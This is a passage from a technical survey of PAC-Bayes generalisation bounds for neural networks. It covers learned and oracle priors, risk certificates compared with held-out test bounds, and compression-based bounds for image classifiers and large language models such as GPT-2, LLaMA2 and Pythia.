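For the 600-unit network, the theorem bounds the average true risk of networks drawn from the final posterior at 16.1%, with 96.5% confidence. A second optimisation, run after SGD, found this posterior by moving the means away from the SGD solution and learning 471,000 variances. Dziugaite and Roy report that moving the means was necessary to get bounds this tight. The second optimisation took 200,000 steps without minibatches, compared with 11,000 steps on batches of 100 images for the original training.

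The SGD solution lies in the region that the posterior covers. Dziugaite and Roy measured distances from the posterior's mean in units of each weight's standard deviation, and found that the SGD solution was closer to the mean than any of 10,000 random draws. But this test is lenient when there are so many weights. The squared distance of a random draw is almost always within 1% of the number of weights, so the SGD solution could have been nearly one standard deviation from the mean in every weight and still passed. Also, a bound on the average risk over a region does not rule out a much higher risk for a particular network inside it.

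Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis was that SGD can find a good solution only when a fairly large region of weight space around it contains networks that are almost as good. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates the claim that flat minima generalise better from the claim that gradient descent favours minima with large volumes, which people often combine in such explanations. The PAC-Bayes theorem supports a version of the first claim, for wide regions not too far from the prior, but not the second.

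The experiments give indirect evidence about SGD. The second optimisation found a wide region of low error near the SGD solution for true labels. When it started from the SGD solution for random labels, it moved the weights considerably and still ended with a vacuous bound. The labels therefore greatly affect what lies around an SGD solution. But Dziugaite and Roy started only from networks trained by SGD, so their results don't show whether another algorithm that fits the same labels would end up near equally wide regions. They left open whether SGD necessarily produces this structure, and suspected that it may require data on which the best possible classifier makes almost no errors.

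## Priors learned from part of the data, compared with a held-out test

Dziugaite and Roy centred their prior on random initial weights, and the KL divergence accounts for most of their bounds of 16% to 22% on MNIST. Centring the prior closer to the trained weights would reduce the divergence. Researchers usually find such a prior by training on some of the data.

### Splitting the data

Take $m$ of the $n$ training examples, chosen without looking at them, and train a network on these alone. Centre the prior $P$ on the result. Then train the posterior $Q$ on all $n$ examples, and compute its empirical risk on the $n-m$ examples that the prior has not seen. Writing $\hat R_{n-m}$ for this risk, the binary KL bound becomes

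$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R_{n-m}\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_Q R\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt{n-m}/\delta)}{n-m}.$$

The proof needs no change, because fixing the first $m$ examples also fixes $P$, and the other examples are still independent draws from $D$. The theorem covers every $Q$, including one that depends on all $n$ examples. However, including the first $m$ examples in the empirical risk would be a mistake, because the prior was fitted to them.

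After the split, each nat of divergence raises the limit on the true risk more, because we now divide by $n-m$ instead of $n$. With 55,000 images, no training errors and a divergence of 2,400 nats, the limit was 4.3%. If we use half the images to learn the prior and the divergence stays the same, the limit rises to 8.4%. But if the learned prior reduces the divergence to 30 nats, the limit falls to 0.14%.

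In 2006, Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor introduced priors learned from part of the data, which they developed further with Shiliang Sun in a 2012 paper. They worked with kernel methods, for which a few parameters are enough to describe the prior and posterior. Later work applied such priors to neural networks.

### The oracle prior

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use the name oracle prior for the ideal prior mentioned in connection with Catoni's localisation, the average $P^*$ of the posteriors from all possible training sets. It gives the smallest average divergence because, for any prior $P$,

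$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P)=\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P^*)+\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|P),$$

where $Q_S$ is the posterior learned from training set $S$. Only the last term depends on $P$, and it is zero when $P=P^*$.

One might expect nothing to beat a prior chosen with full knowledge of $D$. Dziugaite and colleagues found that a prior learned from data sometimes does. Their data-dependent oracle prior is the average of the posteriors over all training sets that share the same first $m$ examples. Let $K_0$ be the average divergence from the ordinary oracle prior and $K_m$ the average divergence from the data-dependent one. For a linear bound like Catoni's, with its parameter fixed and the $m$ examples picked at random, the data-dependent prior gives the lower average bound when

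$$\frac{K_0}{n}-\frac{K_m}{n-m}\ \ge\ \ln\frac1\delta\left(\frac{1}{n-m}-\frac1n\right).$$

The right-hand side is usually tiny, so the bound generally tightens if the divergence falls proportionally faster than the number of remaining examples it is divided by.

In one constructed example, a prior that uses part of the data gives a much tighter bound than the ordinary oracle prior. A linear classifier learns from 100 examples in a single pass, with step size $1/t$ at step $t$. A few input coordinates carry the label, and a great many contain only noise, which ends up in the weights. The noise in example $i$ contributes to the variance of the weights in proportion to $1/i^2$, so the first 24 examples account for about 98% of it. Seeing those examples helps to predict this noise, whereas knowing the data distribution $D$ does not. The average bound is above 100% with the ordinary oracle prior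 and about 15% with the prior conditioned on the first 24 examples.

Nobody can compute either oracle prior for a real network, so Dziugaite and colleagues restrict the prior and posterior to Gaussians and centre the posterior on $w_S$, the weights that SGD returned. If the variances are fixed, the best centre for the prior is the average of $w_S$ over all datasets that begin with the same $m$ examples. They get an unbiased estimate of this average by running SGD again with the remaining examples replaced by fresh ones from the same distribution, which they call a ghost sample. They also estimate it by running SGD on the first $m$ examples alone, which requires no extra data. In both cases, the new run starts from the same initial weights as the original and processes the same first batches in the same order, because SGD's final weights depend heavily on its first few steps.

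The best share of the data for learning the prior is the one that minimises the squared distance between the two centres, divided by $n-m$. For a fully connected network on MNIST, this share was more than 20%. For the convolutional network LeNet-5, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it was between 0 and 10%. The best share was larger with smaller batches, which Dziugaite and colleagues attribute to the greater randomness of SGD. Once 40% of the data was used to learn the prior, the ghost sample no longer helped.

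The best MNIST bound they obtained this way was about 11%, for a posterior centred exactly on the SGD solution, compared with 46% for the best published bound they knew of. Bounds became looser the longer SGD ran, apparently because late training moves the weights in ways the prior can't predict.

They also trained posteriors by minimising the bound directly, as Dziugaite and Roy had done. With this method, the posterior's test error kept falling as the prior was learned from more of the data, up to about 90%. On CIFAR-10 the best posterior had an average error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%. The same type of network trained by ordinary SGD had an error of about 16%.

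### Private priors as an alternative to splitting

A differentially private prior can use every example, but the bound then needs a correction that grows with the influence any one example may have. Dziugaite and Roy tried this on MNIST in 2018, training the prior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with Gaussian noise added at each step. If it runs long enough, its weights follow a Gibbs posterior. This posterior is private for a bounded loss, but the privacy weakens as $\lambda$ grows.

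Raising $\lambda$ from 3,000 to 100,000 reduced the network's test error from 12% to 6% but increased the bound from 21% to 65%. With a split prior and the same architecture, *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* reports an error of 2.0% and a bound of 2.8%. The optimisers and initial weights also differed, so the split may not account for all of the improvement. Another limitation of the private prior is that its privacy guarantee applies to the distribution that Langevin dynamics approaches in the limit. Dziugaite and Roy had no guarantee for a run that stops after finitely many steps.

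### Certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

A risk certificate is a numerical bound on the true risk of a particular trained predictor. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, first posted in 2020 and published in 2021, gave much lower certificates than earlier work. On MNIST, the learned prior came from ordinary SGD on half of the 60,000 training images, with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The posterior started from this prior and was trained to minimise

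$$\left(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R+\frac K2}+\sqrt{\frac K2}\right)^2,$$

where $K$ is the right-hand side of the binary KL bound. This formula is looser than the binary KL bound but tighter than the square-root form whenever the true risk is below 25%. Training used the clamped cross-entropy as the loss. The certificate was then computed for the 0–1 loss with the binary KL bound itself.

The table gives the results on MNIST for stochastic networks, with errors and certificates in per cent.

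| Network | Prior centred on | KL divergence (nats, approx.) | Test error of prior's centre | Test error of posterior | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | random weights | 8,300 | 87.9 | 9.2 | 31.6 |
| Fully connected | weights learned from half the data | 30 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.79 |
| Convolutional | random weights | 6,200 | 94.8 | 5.1 | 21.7 |
| Convolutional | weights learned from half the data | 3 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.55 |

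Learning the prior lowered the certificate by a factor of more than ten because the posterior then stays close to the prior (third and fourth columns). When the prior is centred on random weights, all the learning happens in the posterior, and its KL divergence from the prior reaches thousands of nats. The posterior trained from a learned prior has the same test error as the network at the prior's centre.

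On CIFAR-10, the certificates ranged from 29.0% for a nine-layer network whose prior was learned from half the data to 16.7% for a 15-layer network whose prior was learned from 70%. Using deeper networks and learning the prior from more of the data both lowered the certificates.

### Data-free priors in 2026

The alternative is to keep the prior free of data and accept a weaker bound. In *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor (2026) present bounds that they describe as the first on the classification error of CIFAR-10 networks without a data-dependent prior. Their claim is best read as applying to Gaussian priors around random weights. Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that Lotfi and colleagues had already obtained tight bounds for deep networks in 2022 with a different data-free prior, one that favours compressible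 networks.

The preprint version, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, gives the method and numbers. One improvement is a tighter formula to minimise in training:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q R\le\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R+K+\sqrt{2K\,\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R}.$$

With 55,000 examples, a training error of 5% and a divergence of 2,400 nats, this gives 16.0%. The 2021 formula gives 17.3%, and the binary KL bound itself gives 14.1%.

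It is also possible to minimise the binary KL bound without any such approximation. Write $q$ for the empirical risk and $p$ for the bound, so that $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=K$. There is no formula for $p$, but we can differentiate this equation and solve for the gradient:

$$\nabla p=\frac{\nabla K+\left(\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}-\ln\frac qp\right)\nabla q}{\frac{1-q}{1-p}-\frac qp}.$$

The two terms in the numerator determine how much weight training should give to reducing the divergence and to reducing the training error. Pascal Germain and colleagues used a special case of this in 2009, but later researchers working on neural networks overlooked it.

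Minimising a bound on the cross-entropy still gives the wrong trade-off between training loss and KL divergence from the prior when the goal is to bound the error rate. García-Pérez and colleagues observed that the error rate and the cross-entropy stay roughly proportional during training, so they multiply the cross-entropy by a running estimate of the ratio of error rate to cross-entropy. On MNIST, when they minimised the binary KL bound, this lowered the bound on the error rate from 35.6% to 32.5% but worsened the bound on the cross-entropy.

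Their best CIFAR-10 result was an error bound of 73.8%, at a confidence level of about 97.5%, for a four-layer convolutional network with 9,946 parameters. This is slightly better than the 90% error from guessing. The network's training error was about 59%, and the KL divergence between its posterior and prior was about 2,550 nats. The KL term kept the posterior so close to the prior that the network could not learn to classify well. A four-layer network with 316,000 parameters had a slightly worse bound of 75.8%. For larger networks, the optimiser left the posterior at the prior, and the bound was vacuous.

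On MNIST, the best certificate with a suitably weighted KL term was 31.5%, almost the same as the 31.6% that a similar fully connected network achieved in 2021. The new formulas help when the weight of the KL term is untuned, but progress with priors of this kind has been slow. García-Pérez and colleagues deliberately avoided split priors, arguing that using one on CIFAR-10 amounts to a more complicated train-test split.

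### The comparison with a test set

We can check that objection by comparing the PAC-Bayes bound with a simpler alternative, which is to train a network on the prior's share of the data and use the remaining examples as a test set. The bound is worth the extra work only if training the posterior gives a better guarantee than the test set does.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues made this comparison for 14 published certificates. Eight are from *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*. The other six are from *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, in which Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues studied how the choice and amount of data for the prior affect the result. The table gives both bounds at 96.5% confidence, with the test error of the network at the prior's centre, all as percentages.

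| Dataset and network | PAC-Bayes bound | Test-set bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 14.0 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
| Bioresponse | 31.8 | 29.1 | 26.1 |
| HAR | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Electricity | 22.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Mammography | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, from the second paper | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 50% for the prior | 29.0 | 25.8 | 25.2 |
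| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 70% | 23.8 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 50% | 21.3 | 19.7 | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 70% | 17.6 | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 50% | 19.5 | 17.4 | 16.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.9 |

The test-set bound is lower in 13 of the 14 cases. On CIFAR-10 the difference is between 1.1 and 3.2 percentage points.

Nobody recorded the error of the prior's network on the examples reserved for the certificate, so Picard-Weibel and colleagues reconstructed these test-set bounds by assuming that it equalled the network's published test error. The smallest gap, on Mammography, might disappear with a different sample of test examples. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also based their CIFAR-10 counts on 60,000 training images, when there are 50,000. Correcting this raises each of the six CIFAR-10 test-set bounds by less than 0.1 points. However,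 they used the Chernoff form of the test-set bound, and the exact binomial would be tighter.

The fully connected MNIST network shows the reason for this result. Both guarantees apply the same binary KL formula to the 30,000 images not used to learn the prior. The test-set bound has a complexity term of $\ln(1/0.035)\approx3.4$ nats, while the PAC-Bayes bound has a divergence of about 30 nats plus 9.5 for the logarithmic term. To make up for this at the same divergence, the posterior would need an average error of about 1.5%, lower than that of the prior's network. Its average error was 2.0%, no better than the prior's.

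On Electricity, the one exception, the posterior's gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for diverging from the prior. The PAC-Bayes bound is only 0.2 points above the test error of the prior's network. Even with zero divergence, the logarithmic term would add about 1.3 points to the posterior's training error, so the posterior must have been at least a percentage point more accurate than the prior's network. An exact binomial test-set bound would be about 22.7%, still higher than the PAC-Bayes bound.

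### Small datasets

Holding out test examples should hurt most when the dataset is small, so PAC-Bayes ought to have an advantage there. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* investigates how large this advantage can be.

Its theoretical part concerns a general theorem by Germain and colleagues, which gives a different bound for each convex function used to compare the empirical risk with the true risk. On average over datasets, as on a single dataset, no function fixed in advance can give a tighter bound than the binary KL bound without its $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term. When the posterior equals the prior, this limit is exactly the Chernoff test-set bound. The binomial test-set bound is tighter than the Chernoff bound, so no bound from the theorem can match it in this case.

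The binomial and Chernoff upper limits on the error rate differ considerably for small samples. With one error on 18 test examples and $\delta=0.1$, the binomial limit is about 20% and the Chernoff limit is about 24%.

The experiments were set up to favour PAC-Bayes. The tasks were artificial two-class problems with a single input and as few as 30 examples. For each type of bound, the researchers trained a neural network on 80,000 such tasks to act as a learning algorithm. The network took a dataset and produced a prior and posterior or, for the test-set bound, a single classifier. Its training minimised the average bound. The researchers then measured the results on 1,024 new tasks. They also varied the share of the data used to learn the prior or, for the test-set bound, to train the classifier.

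With 40% of the data used for the prior, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly lower than the Chernoff test-set bound at any split. But the binomial test-set bound, with 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing, gave the lowest guarantee. The paper raises the question of whether any PAC-Bayes bound reduces to the binomial one when the posterior equals the prior. Such a bound would need a different proof.

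The test-set learner had the better guarantee, but at the 40% split its true risk was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes learner, which had seen all the data. Someone who has to use the classifier might reasonably prefer the PAC-Bayes one despite its worse guarantee. However, these are one-dimensional problems, and the learning algorithms were tuned on thousands of similar tasks, which is rarely possible in practice.

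### The case for self-certified learning

Defenders of PAC-Bayes certificates aim for self-certified learning, which uses all the available data to learn a predictor and certify it at the same time. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (Perez-Ortiz, 2021) describes PAC-Bayes bounds as especially attractive for this purpose. With a test-set bound, we can retrain on all the data after testing, but the guarantee does not cover the retrained network. A PAC-Bayes bound, by contrast, covers a posterior that has learned from every example.

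How much this helps depends on how much the posterior learns from the extra examples. In the MNIST experiments with learned priors, it learned almost nothing. Ordinary training on 96% of the images, with the rest used for tuning, gave test errors of 1.52% for the fully connected network and 0.92% for the convolutional one, compared with 2.02% and 1.04% for the certified posteriors. Giving the KL term much less weight in training lets the posterior move further from the prior, but for the convolutional network this reduced the test error only from 1.04% to 1.01% and nearly doubled the certificate, from 1.55% to 2.96%.

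The bound is more useful as a guide to training. It provides an objective that balances fit against complexity, and its value can then help to choose the training settings. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* reports more than 600 training runs on a tenth of the MNIST training data, with different step sizes, prior variances and dropout rates. Runs with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors, so one could choose among them without a validation set. The relationship was clearest for the stochastic network, to which the bound applies, and weaker for the single network at the posterior's centre. This helps when labelled data are scarce, and the certificate only has to rank the candidates well, even if it is looser than a test-set bound.

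Dziugaite and colleagues accept that anyone who only wants the tightest guarantee should train on most of the data and test on a small remainder. They defend learned priors because they want a bound that captures the properties of the data and the algorithm responsible for generalisation, whereas a test-set bound only certifies that a network generalises. Picard-Weibel and colleagues reply that a learned prior gives a good bound only if the network at its centre already generalises, which the bound assumes from the start.

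## Priors that favour compressible networks

A prior centred on random weights gives a KL divergence of thousands of nats, and a bound whose prior is learned from data usually gives a weaker guarantee than a held-out test. Compression bounds instead use a prior that needs no data and gives more probability to networks with short descriptions. They apply to a single fixed network, and researchers have computed them for language models with up to 70 billion weights.

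### From description length to KL divergence

Before seeing the data, choose a code that gives every network $h$ in some countable set its own string of $L(h)$ bits. Suppose that the code is prefix-free, so that no network's string is the beginning of another's. If we toss a fair coin again and again, the tosses start with the string for $h$ with probability $2^{-L(h)}$, and they can't start with the strings of two different networks. These probabilities therefore add up to a number $Z\le 1$, and dividing by it gives a prior:

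$$P(h)=\frac{2^{-L(h)}}{Z}.$$

Now let the posterior put all its probability on one network $h$. Its KL divergence from the prior is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}=L(h)\ln 2+\ln Z\le L(h)\ln 2,$$

so each bit of the description costs at most 0.693 nats.

An ordinary computer file is not prefix-free, because nothing in it marks where it ends. We then have to pay for its length as well. Give length $L$ a total probability of $1/L^2$, which is allowed because these numbers add up to 0.645 over all lengths from 2 upwards, and share it equally among the $2^L$ strings of that length. This adds $2\ln L$ nats. The square-root bound for a single network becomes

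$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln2+2\ln L(h)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A union bound that gives each network $h$ a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$ leads to the same result.

A Gaussian prior gives zero probability to any single weight vector, which is why the earlier bounds needed a stochastic network. The prior here gives positive probability to every network that the code can describe, so the bound covers deterministic networks, in principle any that a computer can store. But the 600-unit MNIST network takes 15 million bits at 32 bits per parameter, which gives the useless 970% bound from the first section. Researchers therefore compress the trained network, or train it in a compressed form, and bound the error of the result.

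### Two cases with 10,000 examples

Take $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. Suppose someone adapts a network that was fixed beforehand by adding an update of 256 bits, such as 16 numbers of 16 bits each. The three terms in the numerator are 177.4, 11.1 and 3.0 nats, and

$$\sqrt{\frac{191.5}{20{,}000}}\approx0.098.$$

The update costs 9.8 percentage points. If the adapted network makes no training errors, the binary KL form limits its true risk to 1.9%.

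Describing a whole network of 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits, or about 78 billion nats. With 10,000 training examples, the square-root penalty in the bound is then about 1,970, nearly 2,000 times the largest possible error rate. Reducing the penalty to 10 percentage points would take about 3.9 trillion examples.

For a network with no training errors, the square-root form of the bound drops below 100% only if the description is shorter than about 28,800 bits, or 2.9 bits per example. A useful compression bound needs either a very short description or very many examples.

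### Pruned networks on ImageNet

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used the compressed size of a network in a PAC-Bayes bound. They compressed networks with methods developed to fit them onto small devices. These methods prune a network by setting most of its weights to zero, then replace each remaining weight with the nearest entry in a short list called a codebook. The compressed description contains the positions of the non-zero weights, the codebook, and the codebook entry that each of those weights uses.

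Zhou and colleagues also shortened the description by adding Gaussian noise to the non-zero weights, which makes the network stochastic. If small random changes to the weights do no harm, some of the stored precision is unnecessary, and the bits it uses can be subtracted from the description length. Hinton and van Camp made a similar subtraction for the extra message carried by their random choice of weights.

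On MNIST, pruning removed all but 1.5% of the weights of LeNet-5, which has 431,000 parameters. This shrank the network from 168.4 to 8.1 KiB, and the noise adjustment reduced the effective size to 6.23 KiB. The bound was 46% at 95% confidence, much looser than the 16% to 22% that Dziugaite and Roy obtained on the easier two-class version of the task.

Earlier work had not produced an error bound for ImageNet below 99.9%, the error from guessing among its 1,000 classes. SqueezeNet, a network that other researchers had already compressed to 0.47 MiB, gave a bound of 98.6% with no noise adjustment. To tighten the bound, Zhou and colleagues trained a MobileNet, a network designed for phones, and pruned 67% of its parameters. The pruned network had an effective size of 350 KiB, a training error of 35% and an error bound of 96.5%. The bound on its top-five error, the rate at which the correct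 class is not among the five best guesses, was 89%.

These figures can be checked by hand. An effective size of 350 KiB is about 2.0 million nats, or 1.55 nats for each of the 1.28 million training images, and $\mathrm{kl}(0.35\|0.965)\approx1.54$. This gives a nonvacuous error bound of about 96.5%, whereas the square-root form would have given a vacuous one of about 123%. Zhou and colleagues suggested that a network with 90% training accuracy, 70% test accuracy and an effective size of 30 KiB would have a sharp bound. By the same calculation, its error would be at most about 32%, close to the actual 30%.

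They also proved that the more a learning algorithm overfits, the more bits its networks need on average. For example, the lower limit of 115,000 nats for memorising random CIFAR-10 labels, derived earlier from the binary KL bound, means that no code chosen in advance is likely to describe such a network in less than about 20 kilobytes. In their experiment, pruning half the weights of a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 caused almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. With heavier pruning, training accuracy fell faster the more labels were random.

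### Training in a random subspace

Pruning starts from a network that nobody trained to be compressible. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, instead restrict training to a small part of weight space. They write the network's $D$ weights as

$$\theta=\theta_0+Aw,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random initialisation, $A$ is a fixed random matrix and $w$ is a vector of only $d$ numbers, with $d$ far smaller than $D$. SGD adjusts $w$ alone. A computer can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $A$ from a random seed, so the description needs to contain only $w$.

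Training then continues with each entry of $w$ rounded to one of a few levels, which are learned at the same time. An arithmetic code uses fewer bits for common levels than for rare ones. If a fraction $p_k$ of the entries are at level $k$, the code uses about $-\sum_k p_k\log_2p_k$ bits per entry. The description also includes the levels at 16 bits each, their frequencies, and the choice of $d$ and other settings. Because the choice of $d$ is included, the researchers can try many values and keep the best bound.

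The table gives bounds on the error rate, in per cent, at 95% confidence. The earlier results also used priors that did not depend on the data. In the last column, training starts from a network pretrained on another dataset, and only the change from that network is encoded.

| Dataset | Earlier best | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7 | 11.6 | 9.0 (house numbers) |
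| Fashion-MNIST | 46.5 | 32.8 | 28.2 (CIFAR-10) |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9 | 58.2 | 35.1 (ImageNet) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 94.6 | 81.3 (ImageNet) |
| ImageNet | 96.5 | 93.5 | – |

The 58.2% on CIFAR-10 is still well below the 73.8% that García-Pérez and colleagues reached in 2025 with a Gaussian prior around random weights.

The best MNIST network took up 0.38 KB, a sixteenth of the size in the earlier work. On ImageNet, the description shrank from 358 to 46.3 KB, but the bound improved only from 96.5% to 93.5% (the text of the paper gives 94.1%). A description of 46.3 KB amounts to about 0.2 nats per training image, so a bound near 94% implies that the compressed network got roughly three-quarters of its training images wrong. Compression had made the network much less accurate than the MobileNet, which had a training error of 35%.

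Starting from a pretrained network lowers the bounds because the change in its weights during further training is easier to describe than a whole network. Lotfi and colleagues point out that such a bound does not explain how the pretrained network became good.

When they shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, the bound was 100% at every value of $d$. When they shuffled the pixels instead, a convolutional network lost its advantage over a fully connected one in both accuracy and compressibility. Replacing SGD with gradient descent on the full training set hardly changed the bounds, which were 11.2% instead of 11.6% on MNIST and 75.3% instead of 74.7% for one type of network on CIFAR-10. Bounds of this quality therefore did not require SGD's minibatch noise. However, the bounds favoured networks with fewer parameters, although larger ones tend to generalise better in practice.

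### Language models with documents as examples

In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to language models, counting each document as one example and smoothing the predictions to bound the loss. A random subspace alone was too restrictive, so they combined it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 4, this reduces the number of entries from 589,824 to 6,144. Their method, SubLoRA, trains the entries of the thin matrices within a random subspace.

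The experiments used GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens. The loss is the average number of bits needed to encode a token, and guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits. Evaluating every document would have been slow, so the bound uses the loss on a random sample of 10,000 documents plus a small term for the sampling error.

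| Training method | Bound (bits per token) | Validation loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The SubLoRA bound is nonvacuous, but the model performs poorly. Its loss of 10.53 bits per token is equivalent to a uniform guess among about 1,500 tokens, compared with about 20 for the ordinary model. Much of the text it generates is ungrammatical.

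The paper also reports that larger models have better bounds, but the bounds for five sizes from 124 to 849 million parameters all lie between 11.95 and 12.12 bits, with no steady trend. The larger models were tuned less, so their bounds could probably be improved. The safest conclusion is that making the model about seven times larger did not loosen the bound.

### Treating dependent tokens as data

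OpenWebText contains far more tokens than documents, but tokens in a document depend on one another. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts each token as an example by changing which quantity it bounds.

Take a model $h$ chosen in advance, and let $\ell_i$ be its loss on the $i$-th token. Compare this loss with its expected value if someone kept the preceding text $x_{<i}$ and drew the $i$-th token afresh:

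$$d_i=\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\mid x_{<i}]-\ell_i.$$

Whatever the preceding text is, $d_i$ has an average of zero. The running total of such terms is called a martingale. Hoeffding's lemma applies to each $d_i$ given the preceding text, so each new token multiplies the expected exponential of the total by no more than an independent example would. The multiplication step in the original proof therefore still works. If the loss has range $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model that the code can describe satisfies

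$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\mid x_{<i}]\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of tokens.

The left-hand side is the model's average loss on fresh next tokens in contexts that occur in the training text, so it does not cover new contexts. If a context almost determines the next token, as in the middle of a famous quotation, a model could do well on a fresh draw just by memorising the original. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often uncertain, especially at the start of a sentence, so memorisation alone could not give a good bound. They also estimated the left-hand side for GPT-2 models of several sizes, using another language model to draw the fresh tokens, and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. This supports using the quantity to measure model quality, but it doesn't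 extend the guarantee to new text.

With so many examples, severe compression is no longer necessary. The released GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters writes fluent text, and rounding its weights after training was enough for a bound of 7.61 bits per token. Bounds were also computed for publicly available LLaMA2 models with about 2 bits per weight, using the Amber dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. For these models, guessing gives a loss of 14.97 bits.

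| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on error in predicting the next token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3 |

The largest model has the worst bound because of its size. At 2 bits per weight, the penalty on the error rate is about 6 percentage points for 7 billion weights and 20 points for 70 billion.

The complexity term in these bounds covers every weight of the model, so the bounds do not require a prior centred on pretrained weights. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text the LLaMA2 models were trained on, but the bounds hold even if it included all of the Amber dataset.

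Lotfi and colleagues compared GPT-2 with Markov chains that predict each token from the few before it, to see whether simple word statistics could achieve similar bounds. The best chain used one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. Longer chains had to store so many statistics that their bounds became vacuous or nearly so. GPT-2's bound fell from 11.1 bits with one token of context to 7.9 with four and 7.6 with 1,024. Very short contexts are therefore enough to achieve most of what the bound certifies.

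### Compute-optimal models

For a given amount of computation, the lowest loss comes from a particular balance between model size and training data, about 20 tokens per parameter. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied what happens to the token-level bound as models grow along this line. Let $N$ be the number of parameters and $b$ the number of bits for each. The complexity per token is

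$$C\approx\frac Nn\,b\ln2,$$

which stays the same at every size if $b$ does.

They replaced the square-root inequality with one that takes account of how much the loss varies. The true variance is unknown, so they compare each token's loss with the average loss that the model's own predictions imply. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the expected loss of the smoothed and compressed model exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

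$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+\text{(loss added by rounding the weights)},$$

where $\Sigma$ measures the variation in the loss and $\sqrt{2C}$ is the cost of smoothing. The largest term is proportional to $C$ rather than $\sqrt C$, which helps because $C$ is small.

For a typical model with a vocabulary of $V=50{,}000$ and 3 bits per parameter, Finzi and colleagues take $C\approx1/9$ and get a penalty of about $1.22+0.03+0.47+0.10\approx1.8$ nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats and uniform guessing gives about 11, so the bound is informative, although the penalty is nearly as large as the training loss. The square-root inequality would give a penalty of about 2.6 nats even before adding the penalties for smoothing and rounding.

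They evaluated the bound for Pythia, a family of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. For each size, they took the checkpoint closest to 20 tokens per parameter and rounded its weights to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because rounding damaged it. The bound improved with size, as the training loss, the variation and the rounding loss all fell. But at 4 bits per parameter, $C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$ together come to about 2.0 nats at every size and make up most of the penalty.

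For the penalty to keep shrinking, larger models must need fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues support this with an argument about how much information a model can absorb. In their argument, a sender and a receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first piece of text using the model's predictions, both train their copies on it, and they repeat this for each remaining piece. The receiver then has the text and the trained model, and the total number of bits sent equals the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the text with the final model gives an estimate of the information in the model.

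For Pythia, this estimate grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. It is higher than the count of 4 bits per parameter at the sizes of the Pythia models, but the fitted curves cross at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The argument is not a proof, because the subtraction needs a lower bound on the number of bits required to encode the text given the final model, and only an estimate is available.

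### Optimised prompts

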